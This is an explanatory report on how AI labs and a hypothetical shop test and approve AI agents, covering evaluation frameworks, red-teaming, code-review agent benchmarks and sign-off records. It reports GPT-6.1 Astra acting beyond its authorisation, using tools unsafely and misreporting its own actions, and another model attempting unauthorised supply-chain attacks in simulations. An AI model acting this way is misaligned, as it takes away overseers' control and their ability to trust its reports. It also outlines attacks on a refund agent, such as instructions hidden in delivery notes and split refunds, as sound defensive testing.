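Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its upcoming model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability. This wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below that level, which is sensible when a test gives only a lower bound. A laboratory that waits for proof of danger will tend to act too late, though acting whenever danger can't be ruled out will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

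On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes the need for a broader approach that builds on the current version. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force, although OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

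In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. This document can be confused with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI kept as the foundation.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a blog post the company published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, internal use, and external release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, which sends that group the Capabilities Report on every covered model. However, a blog post is thin evidence that the procedure has changed.

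### Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use

Models can do damage before public release, because a laboratory's staff use them with access to valuable code and computers. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour check the company ran before allowing internal use. The check had about a dozen tracks, some automated and some done by people. Anthropic combined the results into one recommendation and approved the model for internal use.

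The check did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, when staff were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it. As with the reckless actions described earlier, this was partly because automated tests couldn't easily imitate long sessions.

A one-day check can also miss rare failures, as the shop's 300 test conversations could. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 1,000. A one-day check of 500 realistic sessions would probably miss it, but if staff then ran 20,000 sessions over the following weeks, the behaviour would occur about 20 times.

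The check still has some use despite a missed failure like this, and Anthropic argues for repeating it. A day's delay is short compared with months of training, and even a short check could expose a model that misbehaves in one session out of ten, since such a model would almost certainly misbehave dozens of times in 500 sessions.

The approval also covered only internal use, and Anthropic kept monitoring the model. If the company had relaxed its monitoring because the model had passed, the behaviours might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A laboratory that repeats the check should therefore treat a pass as permission to begin a monitored trial. It should also record any problems that the check missed but monitoring found, because these show which tests need to be longer or more realistic.

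Combining a dozen tracks into one recommendation can hide differences in how thoroughly each was tested, as can four green ticks on the shop's release page. One track might include thorough tests of thousands of short conversations, and another only a handful of long ones. The person approving the model needs to see that difference, particularly if the long conversations are closer to how staff will use the model.

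### Saturated evaluations

An evaluation is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If an old model solves 47 of 50 tasks and a new one solves 49, the difference may be chance. Even a far more capable model could score at most 50.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous skills, which give the clearest reassurance when a model does badly. A model that can't do the easy parts of an attack is unlikely to manage the whole. Once models solve nearly every task, the tests no longer provide this reassurance. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because the tests cover only related skills and a real attack may be much harder.

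In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the result of one saturated evaluation inconclusive. This is better than reporting a pass or a fail, because the people deciding on release then know they need other evidence. By contrast, a reader of the single recommendation in the 24-hour check might not learn that one of the tests provided no evidence on the question.

An automatic gate usually has no setting for "inconclusive". If it blocks every model that scores above the threshold, a saturated test will block all future models, including harmless ones, and staff will soon want to raise the threshold or remove the test. Either change would let models pass without any new evidence about them. The laboratory could instead exclude the result from the pass-or-fail decision, record that the risk now has no working automated test, and have experts assess the risk until someone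 builds a harder test.

### Release rules based on scores

A stricter way to use automated results is to make a particular score a condition of release. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. It also required the model to answer less than 5% of restricted queries.

Publishing a numerical threshold lets outsiders see what the company promised and stops staff from quietly lowering the standard just before a launch. But the threshold may be poorly chosen. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have met the condition, though hardly anyone would call it honest. A developer can also train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it more honest elsewhere.

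Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses evaluation scores as early warnings, with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a plan for safeguards. This safety margin partly addresses the lower-bound problem that OpenAI describes, but only if it is larger than the improvement that better software or more attempts could bring.

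In all three companies' documents, a score can more easily trigger further work than settle whether a model is safe. The xAI conditions most resemble the shop's 5% limit, and they have the same weakness, because someone who sees only that the model passed won't know how lenient the threshold was.

### The case for automation and the objections to it

OpenAI's main argument for automated evaluations is that it now releases models more often, and events since the framework appeared support this. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and had published system cards for GPT-6.2 by early December. If experts had to spend two months on each version, they would still be testing one when the next was ready. As with the shop's weekly prompt changes, some versions would probably get hardly any testing without automation.

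Fixed tests also let laboratories compare versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with better scores in one evaluation tended to behave better in real use, although rates of misbehaviour differed between the test and real use, partly because models can recognise tests. An automated evaluation can therefore be a fair guide to which of two models will misbehave less, even if it poorly predicts how often either will.

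In the same article, OpenAI describes such tests as proxies, since nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. It combines them with evidence from training and deployment and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

The strongest independent criticism is that companies conclude too much from the scores. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI's statements about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, seem to rest on counts of warnings raised in simulated everyday tasks. It argues that such counts can't support a general judgement about a model's character, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic.

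Two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra show why the objection matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than its predecessor to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, as happened with Trivy.

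Both findings could be correct. A model might stay within scope more reliably during office work but go further beyond it during hacking tasks, and the two organisations may have tested it with different safeguards. A company that wants the model to sort invoices could give more weight to OpenAI's result, while one that wants it to test network defences should worry about the institute's. Neither company could decide from a summary that described the new model only as "better aligned". The ranking of two models can reverse when the task changes, so the evidence that good scores predict good behaviour applies only to tasks reasonably similar to those in the evaluation.

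Critics can also point to cases where running automated tests more often would not have helped because the tests covered the wrong behaviours, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

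GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, according to Mint's coverage of a Wall Street Journal report. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which covers the same report, cites Jain's statement that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report did not name the evaluations, so it isn't clear whether they were automated or how much worse the model did.

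A model with these faults would be a serious problem for the shop. It might pay a refund without the required staff approval, and its inaccurate report could then hide the payment from the reviewer. The shop would have to check the payment records instead of relying on the agent's report.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and keeping a model within its scope. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will sometimes try to get past a deliberate restriction.

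A single overall score could have hidden the problem. Suppose the older model scored 80 for persistence and 90 for staying within scope, and the new one scored 92 and 82. The average would have risen from 85 to 87, and the new model would have passed a gate that checked only the average. OpenAI evidently looked at the results separately and decided that the gain in persistence did not make up for the loss elsewhere.

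The Preparedness Framework's role is less clear. None of its capability thresholds measures honesty or respect for authorisation. When OpenAI judges the safeguards for a dangerous model, evidence that the model lied to a user can count against it, but Jain's statement mentions only a high bar for safety and alignment. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as one example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

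The case does show that test results can stop a planned release, even on the day before a laboratory's annual developer conference. Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI had results on the behaviour that worried it and an earlier model to compare them with. A fixed test is probably most useful when, as here, a known fault gets worse from one version to the next.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. OpenAI would have earned money from the release, and it also chose the tests, set the passing score and judged the results. Outsiders can't tell how far below the passing score the model was, or whether a slightly better result would have been enough. GPT-6.2's system cards describe tests for bypassing restrictions, misleading users and exceeding permissions. A reader could check whether the successor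 improved on these, but would still need to know what score OpenAI would have refused to accept.

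## Choosing what people must test themselves

When automated results leave a laboratory unsure about a model, it can ask experts to examine the model in depth. Suppose the shop can afford five expert days, each one specialist's working day, before the refund agent launches. The reviewer has to decide which rows of the coverage map most need testing by a person.

### Ranking the gaps

People may need to test the rows that no scan examined and those where the scan was weak. The reviewer can first remove any row that another quick tool could cover. For example, a scan of the software installed on the server might take a few minutes, and a configuration checker could cover part of the hosting.

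The rows about orders and refunds are harder to automate. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's authorisation or the execution of its tools, so any permissions in its tests are simulated. A scan built on PyRIT could record that the model agreed to show a stranger's order, but not whether the lookup tool would return that order.

The reviewer can rank the remaining rows by a rough estimate of the damage that nobody could undo:

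lasting harm = harm per incident × incidents before somebody stops it × share that can't be reversed

Suppose the agent made 200 wrong refunds of £100 before staff noticed them in the weekly accounts, and the shop recovered a quarter of the money. The lasting harm would be £100 × 200 × 0.75, or £15,000. If the £100 limit failed, ten refunds of £2,000 might go out before staff read the next morning's payment report. Recovering half would leave a loss of £10,000. Exposed addresses are worse than either, because a customer with a simple program could request every order number in one night, and the shop can't make an exposed address private again.

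The formula leaves out how likely each flaw is, because nobody has tested these rows and a guess would be worth little. When two rows have close scores, the one that is easier to exploit should be tested first. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends similar criteria for deciding how much human approval an agent's action needs: how easily the action can be reversed and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect.

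Instructions hidden in delivery notes are hard to rank because the harm they can do depends on the other rows. If the ownership check and the refund limit both work, a hidden instruction that the agent follows can do much less harm, so the expert should test those controls first.

### Matching a test to each gap

A threat-modelling session is useful when nobody yet knows what could go wrong. People who know different parts of the system list who might misuse it, how, and what would stop them. Microsoft suggests asking, for each known type of agent failure, whether it could occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

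A manual attack suits a row with a clear question, such as whether one customer can open another's order. Some rows need review by a domain expert because only an expert can tell whether the result is right. For the shop, that could be somebody who has handled refund fraud. In a limited pilot, a few real customers use the agent under close supervision, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. A pilot is a bad way to look for irreversible harm because the first failure would hurt a real customer.

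The shop could spend its five days like this.

| Gap | Test | Expert days |
|---|---|---|
| Risks missing from the map, and hosting | Threat-modelling session with a developer, a security tester and the refunds manager, for about two and a half hours | 1 |
| One customer seeing another's order, and refunds to the wrong customer | Manual attack with two test accounts | 1 |
| Refunds above £100, or paid twice | Manual attack on the refund tool | 0.5 |
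| Instructions hidden in delivery notes | Manual attack with notes that the tester writes | 1 |
| False claims, including faked photographs | Fraud specialist reads 60 test conversations | 0.5 |
| Ordinary use | Pilot with 100 customers, in which staff approve every refund | 0.5 |
| Flaws that developers fix during the week | Repeat of the failed tests | 0.5 |

In the two-account test, the tester logs in as one customer and asks the agent for the other's order. The agent shows it because the ownership check is missing. All four scans missed this flaw, which a person with two accounts could find within minutes. A developer then adds the check, and the tester spends the rest of the day trying to get round it, for example by switching order numbers halfway through a conversation. The team can turn the successful attack into an automatic test that runs after every weekly change, so it doesn't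 have to pay an expert to repeat the attack.

The attack on the refund tool should include sequences of small requests. During a year of testing deployed agents, Microsoft's red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. In some cases, no single step clearly needed review, but the combined result did. At the shop, the tester could request three £90 refunds on a single £100 order.

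The tester also needs suitable instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human red teamers usually specify the expertise needed, but typically concern non-agentic systems tested through a chat interface. If the shop copied such instructions, its expert might test the refund agent only through chat, without writing a delivery note or calling the refund tool directly.

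### How much of the testing a machine can do

Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by 2025, found that it could no longer do all its testing by hand. The company was building too many products, and new features such as image input and access to tools gave attackers more ways in. The team developed PyRIT to help its testers find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more risks, while still relying on their judgement and creativity.

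The 2026 update partly confirms this division of work. Microsoft warns that testing only the model will miss some of the most damaging attacks on agents, which take several steps and can be found only by testing complete tasks. This is a reason to test the whole system, but not necessarily to have a person do it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes that an AI agent organise the attacks while a human operator focuses on strategy. It cites a benchmark in which frontier models solved up to 61% of 70 attack challenges. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, because red teaming has no standard definition of success. It also stresses that testers need to develop their skills, which would be hard if a machine did all the work.

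A small company can combine these approaches. Once the shop's tester has written one delivery note that fools the agent, another AI agent could try 500 variations overnight. The tester would still need to separate harmful results, such as a changed refund account, from harmless ones, such as unusual politeness.

### Where code review agents fail

The shop could also use an AI agent to review code changes. CRBugBench, a benchmark Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, helps show which changes still need a human reviewer. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built around a known bug and the code change that introduced it. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the project, and the rest were found afterwards.

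The agent receives the change, its description and the project's code, with no hint that there is a bug. It gets credit if at least two of three language models judge that one of its top five comments identifies the bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together these give the 71.9% mentioned earlier, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months before.

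Yang and colleagues then estimated how different conditions affected the odds of catching a bug, holding the other conditions constant.

| Condition | Odds that an agent caught the bug |
|---|---|
| Larger change | 41% lower |
| Change that mixes more kinds of work | 20% lower |
| Bug fix, compared with a new feature | 48% lower |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 55% lower |
| Severe bug | 1.9 times as high |
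| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.6 times as high |

Programming language and project size made no clear difference. On 800 tasks from one company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. The refund agent's code is also private, so a review agent might do worse on it too.

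The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour. The agents spent only about 8% of their steps running code, so a person who tries the software can provide evidence that the agents' reviews often lack.

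*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on security flaws alone. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes that introduced flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent had to explain the cause of a flaw to get credit. The agents detected between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23.

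On average, the agents found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. They found about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more. Unlike in CRBugBench, the size of the change had little or no effect, possibly because SecPRBench excludes very large changes.

In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A mention alone is poor evidence of a flaw for a person deciding which files to inspect, because over 90% of non-empty reports on the repaired versions also mentioned those files.

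A product sold for security review isn't necessarily better at it. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in a general coding tool, while Anthropic's security tool found 7.7 points more, at a much higher cost.

The shop's human reviewer should read changes whose safety depends on several files or on knowledge of the business. This includes even a short change to the order lookup, because the reviewer has to know which customers may open which orders. An agent can be the main reviewer for a small change whose effects are visible in the changed lines.

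### Are people better at finding flaws?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review provides no genuine assurance and that coding agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. These claims are argued rather than measured, and experimental results are more mixed.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared four methods on one open-source medical records system. Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but testers who explored the system freely found more severe ones. Each method found vulnerabilities that the others missed. The two manual methods found about as many vulnerabilities per hour of work as the automated ones, or more. The tools are now old, but the study shows why the total number of vulnerabilities found isn't enough to judge which method is better.

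In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second on a score that rewarded severity and technical difficulty. Nine of its 11 reports described real flaws and two were wrong, whereas eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. The agent also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

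The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. A clean report from a single expert can therefore be weak evidence too. The refund agent is far smaller than a university network, but its tester should still list what they tried, so that nobody mistakes one day's work for a complete examination.

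*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to make a language model break its rules, across 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their attack eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some creative challenges, though, manual users who succeeded were about five times as fast.

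These users chose their own methods, and those who can write an automated attack may simply be more skilled. The researchers initially classified any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up early would mostly lower the manual success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that an average over all human attackers can understate what skilled ones achieve, and that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

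Tools can also find flaws that people have overlooked. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that human attackers may miss simple problems that automated tools detect systematically. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes an automated reviewer whose examination of past code changes led to the discovery of twelve confirmed, previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five production projects.

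The results for people working with tools are less encouraging than they first appear. The table includes the earlier experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers started from GPT-4's review.

| Comparison | What it counts | People | Tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Real flaws found | 3 to 13 each | 9 (best agent) | Not tested |
| Mulla and colleagues | Challenges solved | 47.6% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
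| CRBugBench | Known bugs caught | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| Tufano and colleagues | Planted problems in the review | 50% | 42% | 50% |

The human figure for CRBugBench is 50% because the researchers took half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bugs. The combined figure of 82.1% depends on the same choice, since it adds the caught half (50%) to 64.2% of the missed half (32.1%). Nobody in that study reviewed code together with an agent.

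The way Yang and colleagues selected the bugs may also explain their finding that people were worse than agents at catching severe ones. Users are more likely to report a severe bug than a trivial one after release, so the half that reviewers had missed would contain more of the severe bugs.

In the two comparisons that observed people using tools, the combination was no better than the best single method. Mulla and colleagues' figure may be low because people tried both approaches on the hardest challenges. But the 82.1% figure is right only if a person still finds everything they would have found alone, and Tufano and colleagues' developers mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had flagged. The shop will probably find more if its expert and tools work separately and the reviewer combines their lists afterwards.

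### When a scan is enough

The shop can't devote five days of expert work to every weekly change, and a clean scan is a reasonable basis for approving some of them. Suppose experts have already examined the refund agent in depth, and this week's only change is a minor update to the library that formats dates. The update doesn't affect the agent's tools, permissions, data sources or refund limits. The team can restore the old version in minutes, and a wrongly formatted date does no lasting harm. The existing tests also cover the pages that show dates.

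Similarly, Yang and colleagues think their evidence supports unattended code review by agents only for "narrowly scoped, low-consequence" changes.

The number of changed lines is a poor substitute for these conditions. A nine-line change to curl, a widely used data transfer program, introduced one of the flaws in SecPRBench. The change left a request pointing to memory that the program could release too early. All eight agents commented on the right file, but at least seven described the wrong problem. A few extra words in the shop's system prompt could likewise affect every refund.

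Undoing a change also doesn't always undo its effects. The team could restore last week's lookup function in minutes, but it couldn't make the addresses exposed by the new one private again.

The reviewer should decide in advance what would show that a scan wasn't enough. Clear signs would be a customer complaint that the team traces to a change approved on a scan alone, a restoration that takes a day instead of minutes, or an update labeled minor that changed a permission. After 20 small changes, or after the shop replaces the model, the original expert examination may no longer describe the system in use.

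A lack of complaints proves little, because customers may never learn that a stranger has seen their address. The shop could therefore have a person fully review a random sample of the changes it approved on a scan alone. If it approves 40 a year this way and reviews eight, finding one serious flaw should be enough to stop scan-only approvals until the team understands the cause. Eight clean reviews would be only mildly reassuring, because they could easily happen even if a fifth of the changes had a serious flaw.

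The shop can get more evidence from its own history, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It would collect bugs that past changes introduced, run the current scanner on the code as it was at the time, and count how many the scanner catches. If the scanner misses most of the bugs that came from small changes, the shop should stop approving such changes on a scan alone.

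## Who signs, on what conditions, and what the record must say

The shop now has its rescans, its coverage map and the results of five days of expert testing. Somebody still has to use these to approve or reject the deployment, and the rules for that decision should also work for next week's change.

### What a gate should decide by itself

It is reasonable to let a scan stop a release, because somebody can check the file or conversation a finding points to, and a mistaken stop usually delays the release by a few hours. But a clean report covers only some rows of the coverage map, so a gate that approved releases based on one would also approve the untested rows, which at the shop included refunds to the wrong customer.

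Automatic blocking works badly with a noisy tool, though, because developers will look for a way around a gate that mostly blocks on false positives. A rule should block automatically only if its findings are usually right, or if ignoring a real one could do lasting harm. Other findings can wait for a person to review them. The refund agent's gate might look like this.

| What the gate detects | What happens | Who can make an exception |
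|---|---|---|
| A scan that didn't finish or that examined another version | The release stops | Nobody, since rerunning the scan is quicker |
| A test customer who can open someone else's order, or a refund above £100 | The release stops | Nobody |
| An exposed password, or a critical published flaw in a library | The release stops | The operations director, for up to 14 days |
| An attack success rate above 5% | The release stops | The operations director, for up to 14 days |
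| Any other finding | A security tester decides | Not needed |
| A change to the model, tools, permissions, data sources or refund rules | The reviewer examines the change and the operations director signs | Nobody |
| A small, reversible change with complete and clean scans | The release goes ahead | Not needed |

In the last row, a person decided beforehand which changes can be released on the basis of a scan alone, signed that decision and can withdraw it.

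Exceptions are sometimes sensible. Suppose the dependency scan reports a critical flaw in an image library, but the agent never calls the faulty function and the corrected version breaks the payment page. The developer can ask for an exception, but shouldn't be able to grant it. The operations director would record the finding, the reason, any temporary protection and the end date. After 14 days the gate would block deployment again, because an exception with no end date amounts to switching off the rule and is harder to notice.

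The shop should also count how often the director overrides each rule. If it's nine times out of ten, either the rule is bad or people are ignoring real flaws, and someone needs to find out which.

The case for these sign-off requirements rests on argument. Nobody appears to have compared organisations with stricter and looser approval rules to see which release fewer flawed AI systems.

### The cost in time

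These rules slow releases. If the shop makes 50 changes a year and each needs half a day of review, the reviews take 25 working days. But if 40 of the changes are small enough to approve on a scan, and the shop fully reviews the other ten plus eight of the small ones as a check, it does 18 reviews, which take nine days.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which US government agencies must use and others may adopt, takes a similar approach. Under the framework, an organisation reviewing a change looks only at the controls the change affects and reuses earlier results wherever possible. NIST expects good monitoring to cut the cost of approvals significantly, but this is guidance, not a measured result.

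Delay can also be dangerous. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the refund function, a fix shouldn't wait for next Tuesday's meeting. To avoid skipping the review, the shop could switch off the refund tool while somebody checks the fix, though customers would have to wait for their refunds.

### The authorising official

So far, the refund agent's reviewer has been examining the evidence and expecting to sign. NIST's framework allows different people to do these two jobs. Under the framework, an authorising official must sign. This is a senior person who formally takes responsibility for running the system and is the only one who can accept its risk. The official can delegate nearly everything to a representative, but not the decision or the signature.

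An authorising official usually controls the system's budget or runs the operation it serves. At the shop, this could be the operations director, whose department would deal with wrong refunds and angry customers. The reviewer would become the director's representative.

The process has four main steps.

1. The team assembles a package, which includes the security plan, the assessors' reports, a list of unresolved problems with planned corrections, and a summary.
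2. The official works out how much risk remains, questioning the assessors if necessary.
3. The official chooses whether to accept each risk or have it reduced. If the team corrects a problem, the assessors test again and add the new result without changing the old one. If the official accepts a problem, it stays on the record.
4. The official approves or refuses, and sets the conditions.

If the record keeps the refund agent's old result, a developer who rewrites the lookup function next year can see that the ownership check was once missing and make sure the new version includes it.

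NIST lets an official approve a system for a short live trial, with fewer users, restricted functions or extra logging, instead of approving or rejecting it outright. For example, the operations director could let the system issue refunds of up to £20 to 200 customers, then review the decision after a month.

The framework's acceptance of automated summaries is a weak point here. NIST wants organisations to automate the package as far as they can, and accepts that software may condense detailed results into highlights for the official. An executive can't read everything, but an automatic summary could again reduce the results to four green ticks just before the director signs. NIST does warn that automated tools may not cover every control or technology, and so may not produce enough information for a risk decision. It calls for manual assessments to fill the gaps. The shop should therefore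 make sure the director receives the full list of untested rows, however short the rest of the summary is.

When another organisation has already approved a system, NIST also lets the customer rely on the provider's package instead of repeating the work, but the customer's own official still has to accept the risk. That official considers how old the results are and whether the system will run in a different environment. The shop could treat the published tests of its language model the same way, using them to save work but still making the decision itself.

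The recommendation for personal sign-off has some support from evidence that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but that evidence doesn't come from people approving AI releases.

### Separate jobs and the power to refuse

When a system's failure would do moderate or serious harm, NIST wants the evidence to come from someone independent, with no real or apparent conflict of interest in the system's development, operation or management. At the shop, the developer who wrote the refund function shouldn't also choose the scanner's rules, dismiss its findings and write the summary. A small company may not have a separate security team, but a developer from the website team could check the dismissed findings. The outside tester's report should go straight to the operations director, not through a project manager who has promised a launch date.

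The official also needs to be able to refuse approval. In NIST's framework, the official refuses if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly, and a system that is already running stops. The official can also withdraw approval later, for instance if the team breaks the conditions of approval or lets monitoring lapse.

The operations director's power to refuse approval may exist only on paper. The director's signature means much less if their bonus depends on launching by June, or if the chief executive can quietly overrule a refusal. Whoever can overrule the refusal should have to sign the approval instead and accept the risk in their own name.

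If a director has approved 50 systems and refused none, the systems may all have been good, or the director may sign whatever arrives. Once a year, somebody could submit a package with one important test result missing and see whether the director asks for it. This check and separation of duties are both sensible precautions, but nobody seems to have tested either in AI release reviews.

### Two records of the same decision

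Suppose the operations director approves the refund agent. The shop could record the decision like this:

> Refund agent: security scan passed. Approved.

Or it could write the following record. Its figures come from the shop's earlier made-up tests, and the remaining details are also invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved to issue refunds of up to £100 to customers who write in English |
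| Version | Wednesday's code and the compressed model file, both identified by hash; prompt version 14; lookup and refund tools |
| Scans | Code, dependency, model-file and behavioural scans all finished on this version, with nothing above the blocking level |
| Known accuracy | The code scanner found 12 of 20 planted flaws but none of the 8 missing ownership checks. The evaluator catches about 70% of wrong refunds |
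| Tests by people | An attack with two accounts exposed a stranger's order. Developers added the ownership check, and the repeat attack failed. Attacks on the refund limit and through delivery notes also failed |
| Not tested | Conversations in Polish, conversations of more than 30 messages, and the courier skill, which stays switched off |
| Residual risk | The tests can't rule out 29 wrong refunds a month (£2,900), or more if real requests differ from the tests. A customer may also find a new way to see someone's address. Nobody has estimated that chance |
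| Conditions | Staff read the payment report every morning and can switch off the refund tool within five minutes |
| Signed | Ruth Hale, operations director, 5 March |
| Expires | 3 June, or after 20 small changes if that comes first |
| New review if | The model, tools, permissions, data sources or refund rules change; one customer sees another's data; wrong refunds exceed 29 in a month; or somebody else becomes operations director |

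Most of these entries already exist in the coverage map and the test reports, so the longer record might take an hour to write. If the shop starts selling in Poland in April, the long record will show that nobody tested the agent in Polish, which the short one leaves unclear. If an address leaks, an investigator with the long record can also tell a risk the director knowingly accepted from one everybody overlooked.

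People may be reluctant to list untested areas in the record. A director who has signed such a list can't later claim not to have known about them, so a vague record may feel safer. The shop can reduce this fear by judging people more leniently for a reasonable risk they wrote down than for one they left out.

A form alone won't produce a useful record. IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, a template memo for US government agencies, includes model wording for the official's statement accepting the residual risk. The wording has blanks for the system's name and the assessment date, but the conclusion that the risk is "acceptable" is already filled in. An official could complete the statement without describing any risks.

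Treating gaps as problems to resolve may work better. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit foundation for software security, recommends that testers of AI agents set minimum coverage in advance, including which layers to test and how deeply. It also recommends that they report every category of threat they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Under that rule, the refund agent's first four scans could not have produced a clean report, because six rows of the map would have appeared as findings.

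Including scope statements like these is also only a recommendation. A company could test them cheaply by giving some reviewers the short record and others the long one, then comparing how many in each group notice that an important test is missing.

### Expiry dates and new reviews

An approval is based on the state of a system on one day. NIST has officials set an end date for the approval or a schedule for reviewing it, and lets an organisation define events that trigger an earlier review. These can include a new threat, a rise in findings, a change to the system or its suppliers, and a change of authorising official. The new official must examine the current risk and, if it is acceptable, sign for it personally.

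Some events call for a new scan but not necessarily a new review. The dependency scan should run every night to catch newly published flaws, and finding a critical one reopens the approval. A major update to the code scanner calls for a rescan and a new planted-flaw test.

NIST defines a significant change by its likely effect on security or privacy, so a new operating system counts only if it is likely to affect either. However, a series of changes that each fall below this threshold can still create a substantial combined risk. If each small change independently has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the scans miss, the chance that at least one of 20 changes does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

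NIST lets an organisation drop the end date if the system has had one complete review from scratch and the organisation's monitoring programme is rigorous enough to keep the official informed. The refund agent wouldn't qualify on launch day, because the shop would have no monitoring results yet, but it might after a year.

Renewals can become routine too. If 12 approvals expire on the same day, the director will probably renew them without reading much. The shop could require one new piece of evidence for each renewal, such as the result of repeating the two-account attack.

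The figures of 90 days and 20 changes are guesses. Neither NIST's guidance nor any measurement supports these specific numbers, so the shop should adjust them as it learns. For example, if a review in June finds a serious flaw that was introduced in the second week of March, the period was too long.

### Writing out the argument

A safety case is an argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, with evidence for each step. The long record lists the evidence without explaining why it is good enough. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about using them for the most capable AI models is still young.

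Part of a safety case for the refund agent might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What else must be true | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer can't see another's order | The code scan was clean | The scanner would report a missing ownership check | No. It missed all eight that the shop planted |
| One customer can't see another's order | The two-account attack failed after the correction | The tester tried the main ways a customer might ask | Probably, but only in English |
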